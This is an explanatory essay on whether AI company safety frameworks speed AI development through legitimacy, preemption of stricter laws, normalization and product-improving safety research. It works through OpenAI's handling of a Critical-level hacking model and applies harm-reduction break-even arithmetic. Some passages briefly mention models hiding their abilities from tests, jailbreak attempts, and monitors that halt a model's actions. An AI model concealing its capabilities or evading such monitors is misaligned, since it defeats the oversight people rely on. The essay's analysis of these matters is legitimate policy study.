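# Do AI Safety Standards Legitimize and Speed the Activities They Govern?

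## What are frontier AI safety frameworks, and what is the worry about them?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes about its most advanced models. The company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and states what protections it will require for each before it continues training the model or releases it. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Many of these companies have also signed a voluntary code, a shared set of commitments that the law doesn't require them to make.

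Companies write frontier AI safety frameworks to reduce the risks of developing frontier AI. Critics worry that the frameworks also speed up development by making it look responsible. Supporters reply that frameworks slow releases down and make later legislation easier.

### One threshold, from the test to the halt

OpenAI's rule on hacking is useful to follow from start to finish because a model crossed its threshold in 2026 and the company had to apply the rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

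A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unreported flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that one person with such a model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

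Neither description contains a number, so someone has to judge whether a model fits it. OpenAI's staff run tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing of a model called Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws that had been made public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded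 that Astra was its first Critical model.

The protections have to cover both people misusing the model and the model doing harm without being asked. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. To keep the model from doing harm on its own, OpenAI uses automated monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop it partway through a task. OpenAI requires protections against this second danger inside the company too, well before any customer uses the model.

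If the safeguards for a High model are not ready, OpenAI's policy is not to release it. For a Critical model, the policy is to "halt further development", but only until OpenAI has *specified* what adequate safeguards would be. A separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing those activities involving the model that fell short of its new security controls. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

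Supporters and critics of these frameworks can both cite those twenty-seven days. Supporters can point out that a written rule made a company stop some of its work and build stronger protections, while critics can point out that OpenAI used the wording of the same rule to announce that its most dangerous model yet was fit for release.

### From one company to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September that year, and OpenAI followed in December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. Eleven months after that first version, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) still had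 only three detailed policies to compare, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Most of the other frameworks came after the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no protection could keep the risk below the threshold. The text contains no penalty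 for companies that break these commitments.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By March 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks, and the December update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories have published no framework, while IBM and Samsung have published narrower documents.

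The twelve differ a good deal in what they promise. METR found that all of them describe protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI give no such conditions, though all four had signed the Seoul text, promising not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

The number has apparently not grown since, although the evidence is incomplete. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. They found no published framework at Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The other five were already among METR's twelve. Twelve is therefore still the best count, though a company outside the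 nine could have published a framework since December.

The frameworks' contents and legal standing have changed much more than their number. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the International AI Safety Report that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few governments were starting to turn parts of it into law. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Any claim about how the frameworks affect the pace of AI therefore needs to specify which version it refers to.

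### Three claims inside one worry

The claim that safety frameworks speed up AI consists of three linked claims, and people who argue about it often switch between them without noticing.

1. The legitimacy claim: frameworks make AI development more legitimate.
2. The speed claim: that added legitimacy makes development faster.
3. The net-harm claim: the added speed does more harm than the protections prevent.

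Legitimacy here means the belief among the public, customers, staff, investors or officials that an activity is proper and may continue. For example, an AI company gains some legitimacy when an engineer who once refused to work there takes a job after reading its promise to stop if its models become too dangerous.

The frameworks could legitimize AI development without speeding it up. Even if they reassure everybody, development still depends on chips, electricity, researchers and money. If investors would have paid for the data centers anyway, reassuring them does not bring the next model any sooner. The reassurance might also only move customers between companies. If a bank chooses a supplier with a framework over one without, the first company gains business at the second's expense, and the industry as a whole may go no faster.

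The speed claim can be true while the net-harm claim is false. Suppose frameworks bring each generation of models forward by a month, but are also the reason those models refuse to help strangers break into hospital networks. Defenders and lawmakers would have a month less to prepare, but the protections could prevent more harm than the lost month causes. If the protections were weak, the frameworks could easily do more harm than good.

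Each link therefore needs its own evidence, whether for or against. A poll in which people felt more at ease with AI companies after reading their frameworks would support the legitimacy claim but not the other two. Evidence that a framework delayed a release would show that its protections constrain what a company does, which matters a great deal for the net-harm claim, but it would not show that the document had no influence on investors, recruits and officials.

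Critics often also accuse companies of safetywashing, which means presenting work or conduct as safer than it is for the sake of reputation. A company would be doing this if it published thresholds so vague that no test result could ever cross them. There is some reason for suspicion, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how their companies behaved commercially and on legislation. But the worry about speed also applies to sincere frameworks. A framework with protections that work might confer more legitimacy than a hollow one, because it would hold up under scrutiny. Better frameworks therefore don't remove the worry, because they may strengthen legitimacy as well as improve protections. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

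### Why needle exchange is relevant

People in public health have had a version of this argument for decades about harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less harmful without requiring people to stop it. Needle exchange is the classic case. People who inject drugs can catch HIV and hepatitis C by sharing needles, so these programs hand out sterile needles and take back used ones. *Syringe services programs*, a County Health Rankings evidence guide for local health officials, finds strong evidence that such programs reduce HIV infection and needle sharing.

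Opponents have always argued about more than HIV. They say that the programs encourage drug use, a claim that combines several mechanisms with separate names.

One is risk compensation, which means behaving less cautiously because a safeguard has made the activity feel safer. For example, a man who limited himself to injecting drugs twice a week, partly for fear of HIV, might start injecting every day once clean needles are easy to get. A related idea is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone or something else will bear or soften the consequences. The usual example is a car owner who stops locking the doors once an insurer has agreed to pay for theft. Insurance shifts the loss to the insurer without making the car any safer.

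Normalization is a rise in how acceptable an activity seems to people in general, including those who do not take part. For example, walking past a needle exchange every day could lead a teenager who has never used it to think of injecting as one of the things adults do.

A review quoted by Drug Policy Facts, a reference collection on drug research, concludes that most of the evidence shows drug use unchanged or lower where needle exchange programs operate. It found no increase in new users in Amsterdam or New Haven after exchanges opened there, but it also reports scattered cases in which drug use rose. In 1998 Donna Shalala, then the US health secretary, said that needle exchange could save lives "without losing ground in the battle against illegal drugs", as quoted in Drug War Facts' *Syringe Exchange*. In Drug Policy Facts' *Syringe Service Programs Are Safe, Effective, and Cost-Saving*,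 Jonathan Mermin, a senior US public health official, summed up nearly thirty years of research in much the same way.

This evidence calls for some caution. Shalala and Mermin were officials advocating a policy, and the review's evidence that community norms had not shifted came from measures such as hospital admissions for overdose, which are a poor guide to what teenagers think. Economists studying the American opioid epidemic have since reopened the question, and some of their findings are awkward for supporters.

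Even so, this evidence is far better than the evidence on AI. It is also the right kind of evidence, because researchers separately measured whether neighborhoods grew more accepting of drugs, whether people injected more, and whether fewer people ended up sick or dead. These questions closely match the claims about legitimacy, speed and net harm that are combined in the worry about AI.

### Where the comparison strains

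Drug users and AI companies are different enough that no result carries over unexamined.

The effects of AI safety frameworks are hard to isolate, partly because there are very few AI companies. A researcher can compare many towns that opened a needle exchange with many that did not, but only twelve AI companies have frameworks, and they copy from each other. OpenAI notes in its framework that some of its reporting parallels Anthropic's and that Meta's document informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. This makes it hard to find a comparable company that the frameworks have not influenced.

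AI companies also compete with one another, and needle exchange has no parallel to this. A company that delays a model may lose customers and staff to a rival that did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now takes this into account, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates the measures the company plans to take whatever others do from stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Competition also matters for the claim that safety standards speed up development, since anything that lets one company move faster puts pressure on the rest.

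OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests on Astra, judged the safeguards sufficient, and can revise the threshold next year. Drug users who collect clean needles usually don't write the policy of the health department that funds the clinic. A company that writes its own rules and can attract investors by looking safe has a motive for safetywashing that those drug users lack.

The last difference may be the most serious. A drug user who grows careless after an exchange opens also endangers partners and friends, but much of the risk is to his own body, so he has a reason to be careful with or without the program. Almost all of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm would be among people who have no say in what the company builds. The conditions for moral hazard therefore exist before anyone publishes a framework, and a finding that drug users stay careful when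 a safeguard is introduced is weaker evidence that companies would.

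## How could a safety standard speed AI development, and who thinks it does?

People who believe that safety standards speed up AI development disagree about how this happens. Some think that developers take bigger risks once they feel protected. Others think that standards reassure the investors, recruits and officials whose support a developer needs, persuade lawmakers to leave the companies alone, or get the public used to AI development. A separate argument is that safety research can turn an awkward product into one that sells. Each argument depends on several steps, and if any step fails, the standard doesn't speed up development in that way. Supporters of frameworks also make arguments with several steps, but conclude that frameworks slow development.

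### Developers who feel protected

A safety standard could speed AI development through risk compensation. Suppose a company lists the dangers it can think of, tests its new model for each, and finds that the model stays below every threshold. Without a framework, its managers would have had only their own unease to go on and might have waited. Reassured by the results, they train the next model sooner or make it larger.

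Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that the companies are too confident. They wrote the piece for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and they expect artificial superintelligence to end in disaster if anyone builds it soon. They examined the frameworks that five companies had published by March 2025. They mainly object that each company lists particular dangers and guards against them one at a time, without estimating the total risk, which would include dangers nobody has thought of. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable to, because the testers may have missed the right way of asking or the model may have hidden what it can do. To make this point, Collman and colleagues add words that they think the companies left out, such as inserting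 "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind writes of models that "pose risks of severe harm".

Collman and colleagues also noticed a change that bears on behavior as well as wording. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, but it dropped this promise in a later version. A company that expected to pause would presumably keep the money ready. But Anthropic might have dropped the promise under commercial pressure, without feeling any safer than before. Collman and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives, because they think companies avoid honest estimates for fear of how investors and policymakers would react. A manager who avoids giving an estimate for that reason hasn't been made complacent by the framework. The evidence is much stronger that the frameworks express too much confidence than that they make anyone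 bolder.

Anthropic (2026) describes the opposite experience in a post introducing the third version of its policy. It reports that some models came near a threshold without clearly crossing it, and that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. On this account, the framework gave staff a reason to be careful when they were unsure. A critic could answer that, as Anthropic admits, more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

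If frameworks make developers bolder, we would expect a company to accept more danger for the same protection after it adopts one. It might cut testing short after a clean result, or take a bigger jump in computing power between rounds of tests. The best evidence would be minutes of the meetings where managers decide to go ahead, since these would show whether anybody cited the framework as a reason to stop worrying, but companies rarely publish them.

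### Investors, recruits and officials who feel reassured

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at a program called AI Safety Camp, set out the argument about outsiders in 2024. He distinguishes between how safe an AI system is and how safe people think it is. An AI company depends on other people being willing to keep it going. DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019, and Ellen thinks it could bear such losses only because Google covered them. If OpenAI caused a mass catastrophe, he reasons, staff would leave, customers would stop buying and regulators would close it down. Outsiders can therefore restrain a company, but only if they see the danger. Ellen argues that safety teams make the danger harder to see by fixing the faults that customers notice and publishing research on making future systems safe. Outsiders then worry less, he says, and the company gets the money, engineers and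 permission to build something bigger.

Ellen concludes that safety staff at these companies do more harm than good. This conclusion depends on the further premise that nobody can make general-purpose AI safe at its current size and pace of development. Engineers who design cars or medical devices first define a product's purpose and users, but a chatbot meant for everyone and every purpose has no such limits. If the premise is true, safety work can hardly make AI safer and mostly produces reassurance. Otherwise, it also provides real protection, and its net effect depends on how the protection compares with the effects of the reassurance.

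A philosopher who debated Ellen online found the conclusion hard to believe because it implies that AI companies should spend less on safety. The philosopher also doubted that investors or regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a better team would add little reassurance. A team that measures dangerous abilities might also alarm people. Ellen replied that having such a team is good marketing too, because the company is showing clients how powerful its product is. That may well be true of some clients, but if reassuring and alarming results both help the company, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

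In 2025 Ellen applied the argument to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 saying they wanted to put safety first. People worried about AI risk encouraged engineers to apply, and sympathetic billionaires provided early money. Anthropic then began competing with OpenAI to build the most capable models, and Amazon invested $8 billion in it. Ellen sees a similar sequence at DeepMind and OpenAI. But all three companies got their early support before any of them had a safety framework, so their history is at most evidence of the effects of a reputation for caution. Even those effects are disputed. One of Anthropic's first investors has said the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, though safety-minded backers may have helped them recruit.

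Recruitment is the step with the best testimony, which comes from a defender of frameworks, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he regards as a good thing. Whether this speeds up AI depends on what those people would have done otherwise. An engineer who would have stayed in academic biology adds to the total effort, but one who would have gone to OpenAI does not. One critic of Anthropic says that dozens of its staff work on making models more capable but would refuse to do so at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a claim that an anonymous survey could check.

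Collman and colleagues expect that honest estimates of the risk would discourage investors. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI goes wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%, and investors have still given his company billions of dollars. This is a rough test, since a chief executive's guess carries less weight than a formal assessment. But if frameworks attract investors by hiding the danger, his estimate should have deterred some of them. A more careful test would look for money that moved into AI from other industries soon after a company published its framework.

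### Voluntary rules in place of binding ones

Companies' safety frameworks could convince a government that might otherwise have limited what they can build that the problem is already being handled. The government might then do nothing, or write the companies' own rules into law, and the companies would move faster than under a stricter law. Siméon Campos warned of this effect, known as regulatory preemption by self-regulation, in 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first policy.

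Campos had been working on AI standards and studying how dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, manage risk. American regulators require nuclear reactors to be designed so that core damage would, in theory, occur no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos found no such numbers in the AI frameworks. Anthropic wrote that a model at its third safety level would be "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, and he objected that the word could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

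Campos argued that the frameworks were oversold. Advocates describe an ambitious version, but companies publish weaker ones. When somebody criticizes a weak framework, advocates reply that it is only a first version, or that nobody can expect more from a voluntary commitment. Officials struggle to tell strong frameworks from weak ones because the difference lies in details that nobody has quantified. Campos expected companies to push for weak rules and officials to accept them, because such rules seem to offer safety without slowing progress. He wanted companies to rename the documents "voluntary safety commitments" and to state near the top of each that the company did not recommend it as public policy.

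Paul Christiano, who had helped to invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and had recently joined the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board, defended frameworks in the same year. He agreed with much of the criticism, writing that voluntary rules would probably never cover every company or get enough oversight. He said he would have serious reservations about frameworks if he thought they made regulation harder, but he expected them to make it easier. Lawmakers who want to require a precaution can point to a company that already takes it, and people will have some practice in the necessary procedures by the time a law passes. Christiano also thought that, along with the companies, frameworks legitimize the idea that safe development may require serious precautions. Where he recommended frameworks, he believed the likely alternative was less action, so they would not displace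 a stricter law.

Much of this disagreement is about whether lawmakers would have time to replace a weak first rule with a better one. One defender told Campos that they would, because new chances to regulate would keep coming as AI grew more important to the economy. Campos thought dangerous systems would arrive too soon to count on a second attempt.

Later events give both men some support. Anthropic notes that governments in California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks, much as Christiano hoped. It also admits that policy has shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety has made little headway with the American federal government. But a law can also result from preemption if it took the place of a stronger one. Ellen's example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate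 precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop that approach, arguing that best practices did not exist yet and citing ambiguities it had run into when applying its own policy. It gave the amended bill some support, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had used its experience with a framework to argue for a weaker law, although nobody has shown that the argument changed any votes.

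When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, one participant in the 2023 debate wrote that the critics' view of frameworks had aged better than his own. Another replied that political support for any kind of slowdown had fallen short of his hopes, and that this was even worse news for those who had demanded an immediate pause. His point matters for the theory that frameworks displace strict laws, because they can only displace laws that would otherwise have had a chance of passing. If the theory is right, legislators should cite frameworks when they reject stricter bills, and voters should care less about a strict bill after reading about a framework. Researchers have tested the prediction about voters with the codes of other industries.

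### An activity that comes to seem normal

People who never deal with an AI company can still come to see what it does as normal. Critics saw this danger in the title of Anthropic's policy. Scaling means building larger models with more data and computing power, and the phrase "responsible scaling" implies that a company can do this responsibly and will continue unless something unusual turns up. Campos thought the name ruled out in advance the option of not scaling, and suggested that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better one. He had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers how likely a model at Anthropic's third safety level was to cause human extinction, and several put the chance above 1% a year.

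Christiano partly agreed. He thought it reasonable to complain that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not behaving responsibly, and he worried that the name could give people a false sense of security. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose titles without the word "responsible".

A student who hears that AI companies have numbered levels of danger, with a procedure for each, may conclude that building dangerous AI is a normal, well-run trade. She could also conclude that the work must be alarming if the people doing it have written down when they would stop. Supporters of frameworks hoped for the second reaction. They believed that many people who reject an immediate pause would accept a conditional one, and that publishing a stopping point would get those people used to the idea of stopping.

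Anthropic has since weakened that lesson, because it no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a rival has released one first. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they also think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow in practice.

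If frameworks normalize AI development, polls should show acceptance growing among people with no connection to the industry, and growing fastest among those who have heard of the frameworks. The frameworks' effect would be difficult to isolate, because people who use a chatbot every day probably get used to AI anyway. Even a large change in opinion speeds up development only if somebody acts on it, for example when a town approves a data center it would once have refused.

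### Safety research that improves the product

Some safety research makes a model more useful, which attracts customers and investment. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, traces this through the history of the leading companies. Its central example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped invent. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Christiano and his colleagues saw RLHF as a first step toward supervising more powerful systems.

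OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a set of language models. Its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. One of the project's leaders argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about safety joined for that reason. ChatGPT used techniques from both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

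*What just happened?* contains similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. DeepMind presented its Sparrow chatbot as work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Sparrow later helped Google develop Gemini. Anthropic's first paper proposed using a general-purpose assistant to study alignment, which required building the assistant first. The essay's author calls this pattern pessimization, the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He is confident that it happened, but less confident that faster AI has been bad for the world.

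Christiano disputes the main example. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. The essay cites the raters' comparison in reply, since by its account the larger model had learned from such examples and still lost. This is good evidence, but as Beth Barnes pointed out to the essay's author, the smaller model had been trained on the raters' preferences, which may have inflated its score. Christiano also argued that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster once they found out. The essay replies that safety researchers have said this about one ingredient of progress after another, until hardly anything was left that could slow AI down later. That is a fair criticism of the habit, but it doesn't settle whether the argument was right about RLHF.

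Outsiders have trouble telling progress in safety from progress in capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, to describe research presented as safety work that improves safety no more than it improves a model's other abilities. To measure how easily this could happen, they gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to best separate the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, where 100% means identical and zero means unrelated. Agreement was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The average agreement among capability tests was 67.5%,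 so these two alignment tests behaved much like capability tests.

A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher alignment score, and advertise the increase as a gain in safety. But the correlation shows only that capable models score well on these tests. The argument about RLHF depends on safety research having made the models capable, and the correlation doesn't show that.

The link to frameworks is even weaker. To meet the requirements of its policy, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Probably few customers would pay extra for that. They might pay extra if a framework required models to follow instructions more reliably.

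Companies could test this argument directly by training the same model with and without a safety technique and seeing which version customers prefer. To show that the technique sped up the whole field, one would also need to know how soon someone would have found it for purely commercial reasons.

### How standards could slow development

A safety standard affects the speed of AI development most simply by using staff and computing power for testing, security and screening that a company could have used for its next model. Anthropic hoped that its policy would act as a "forcing function", meaning that staff would have to build a safeguard before launching the model that needed it. It reports that this worked for its third level of safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost to the company. If the cost was reasonable, the rule probably didn't slow Anthropic down much.

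Higher levels could have caused a much longer delay. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, whose strictest security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. RAND judged that standard "currently not possible". A company that had promised to meet it before continuing development would have had to stop. Anthropic revised its policy before reaching those levels, partly because it thought no company could meet such requirements alone. If companies generally relax rules that become very expensive, those rules can cause only small delays.

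A company can also withhold a finished model. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research until after ChatGPT came out, and even *What just happened?* gives it credit for that. But Anthropic had no framework at the time. When a company with a framework holds a model back, it may be doing what its leaders would have done anyway. It may also keep using the model to build the next one, so development continues while customers wait.

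Frameworks can also slow the industry if they lead to laws that require more than companies already do. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the tests left so much doubt about whether models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic could make only a weak case to others.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument is that competitors imitate one another's practices. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. If the practice is slow and expensive, such as several weeks of testing,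 every company that copies it slows down a little and none of them falls behind the others.

Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension here". A company in the lead can do more to push its rivals to improve their safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record validates the strategy. As head of the company, he has every reason to think so, and Ellen concludes from the same record that Anthropic has cemented a race to the bottom. The story about recruits fits both views. An engineer who joins because of a safety practice gives rivals a reason to copy it, but may then work on a model that those rivals will have to match.

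Publishing a framework also gives outsiders grounds to criticize the company. Christiano thought it good for developers to claim publicly that they are acting responsibly, because they then face criticism if they can't defend the claim. Critics have used Anthropic's policy this way. In 2025 a journalist pointed out that Anthropic had begun treating a model as level three without publicly defining level four, which it had promised in 2023 to do first. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. After the 2026 revision, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. A defender of the revision was surprised at how few specific promises anyone could cite.

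The published record made Anthropic's reversal easy to see, but the company went ahead anyway. Criticism of this kind will slow a company only if the critics, or the people they persuade, can withhold something it needs, such as labor, money or legal permission.

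## How much extra activity would cancel the benefit of a safeguard?

In the 1990s, drug policy researchers worked out how to weigh extra activity against extra safety. Their arithmetic is simple, and it can be applied here if a safety framework speeds up AI development by one of these routes.

### Harm as a product

American drug policy at the time aimed mainly to reduce drug use. Reuter and Caulkins (1995), in *Redefining the goals of national drug policy*, reported the recommendations of a working group that wanted officials to aim at reducing total harm as well. They treated total harm as a product:

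total harm = amount of activity × average harm per unit of activity

Cutting either factor lowers the total unless the other rises enough to offset the cut. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, gave an example of a policy that might not lower the total. If prosecutors charge pregnant women who take drugs, some may stop, but those who continue may avoid prenatal care. They thought a government should sometimes accept more drug use if the use became substantially less harmful.

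In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), Robert MacCoun distinguished two ways to reduce the amount of a risky activity: discouraging people from doing it at all (prevalence reduction) and getting them to do less of it (quantity reduction). A third strategy is to make the activity less harmful when people do it (harm reduction). In *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (2008), MacCoun and Martin wrote this as a formula in which total harm is the harm per dose, times the number of users, times the amount each one consumes, summed over the types of harm.

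For AI, prevalence could be the number of companies building advanced models, and quantity the number each company builds. A framework is meant to reduce the harm per model, but it could also raise the other two numbers, for example by reassuring investors enough that they fund a new company.

The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) explains why the factors tend to move together. When a drug seems less dangerous, more people may start using it, fewer may quit, former users may relapse, and current users may take more. Similarly, a company might start developing AI, carry on when it would otherwise have stopped, resume work after a pause, or train its next model sooner.

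### The break-even point

Say that a safeguard cuts the harm per unit of activity by a fraction r, and that activity grows by a fraction g because of the safeguard. Total harm is then (1 + g)(1 − r) times what it was before. The benefit disappears when that product equals 1, which happens when

g = r/(1 − r)

A 25% increase in activity cancels the benefit of a safeguard that removes 20% of the harm, and a 100% increase cancels one that removes half. Stronger safeguards take much more activity to cancel. Tobacco researchers use the same calculation. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* gives the example of a product 90% less dangerous than the original, which ten times as many people would have to use to cause the same number of deaths. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* calculates that, for a product 99%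 safer than smoking, 99 people who previously used no nicotine would have to take it up to offset one smoker who switched.

The formula also gives the cut in average harm needed to offset a given increase in activity. In *Is Prevalence an Appropriate Target for Drug Policy?*, Reuter expected legalization to increase drug use but saw no way to predict whether it would be by 50% or 500%. To keep total harm from rising, legalization would have to cut the average harm by a third if use rose 50%, and by five-sixths if it rose 500%.

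Only activity that the safeguard causes belongs in g. AI development has grown enormously since Anthropic published its first policy, but growth that would have happened without any frameworks doesn't count against them.

An average can also mislead when a few cases account for most of the harm. MacCoun and Martin point out that a small group of heavy users suffers and causes most of the harm from drugs, so harm from cocaine stayed high even as the number of users fell. Extra AI activity might likewise mean a hundred more customer-service chatbots or one more model that can break into hospital networks. If a framework mainly brings forward the most powerful models, 10% more activity could add far more than 10% to the harm.

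### Safeguards that cover only part of the danger

Most safeguards work against some harms and leave others alone. A clean needle protects against HIV but not against an overdose. Let a be the harm per unit that the safeguard covers and b the harm that it doesn't. The safeguard removes a fraction r of a, so the harm per unit falls from a + b to a(1 − r) + b. The break-even growth is now

g = ra/(a(1 − r) + b)

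If the covered and uncovered harms are equal and the safeguard halves the covered one, 33% more activity cancels the benefit, compared with 100% when the safeguard covers everything. The table shows the break-even growth for other cases.

| Cut in the covered harm | All harm covered | Half covered | One-tenth covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 900% | 82% | 10% |
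| 99% | 9,900% | 98% | 11% |

If a safeguard covers all of an activity's harm, raising its effectiveness from 90% to 99% makes the growth in activity needed to cancel its benefit eleven times larger. If it covers only half the harm, the same improvement makes little difference, because almost all the remaining harm is of a kind the safeguard doesn't address. Even a perfect safeguard's benefit is cancelled once activity grows by a/b of its original level, where a is the harm the safeguard covers and b is the harm it doesn't.

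This would matter a great deal for a framework that dealt better with misuse, where people use a model to do harm, than with loss of control, where a model does harm that nobody asked for. In OpenAI's tests, for example, attempts to trick Astra into helping with attacks succeeded 79% less often than with its predecessor. If harm from misuse fell in the same proportion and misuse were the only danger, activity would have to grow by about 380% to cancel the benefit. If loss of control were just as dangerous to begin with, and training a model to refuse bad requests did nothing about it, growth of about 65% would be enough. Both figures overstate the growth needed, since an attacker can try again and Astra can do more damage than its predecessor each time an attempt succeeds.

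Nobody knows how large a and b are for AI. But Collman and colleagues complain that frameworks leave out dangers nobody has thought of. In these terms, their complaint is that companies treat b as zero.

### Where the arithmetic fails for AI

Caulkins and Reuter doubted that anyone could calculate the total harm from drugs, because no common unit measures both battered children and burglaries. Calculating the total harm from AI raises the same problem and two others that are more specific to AI.

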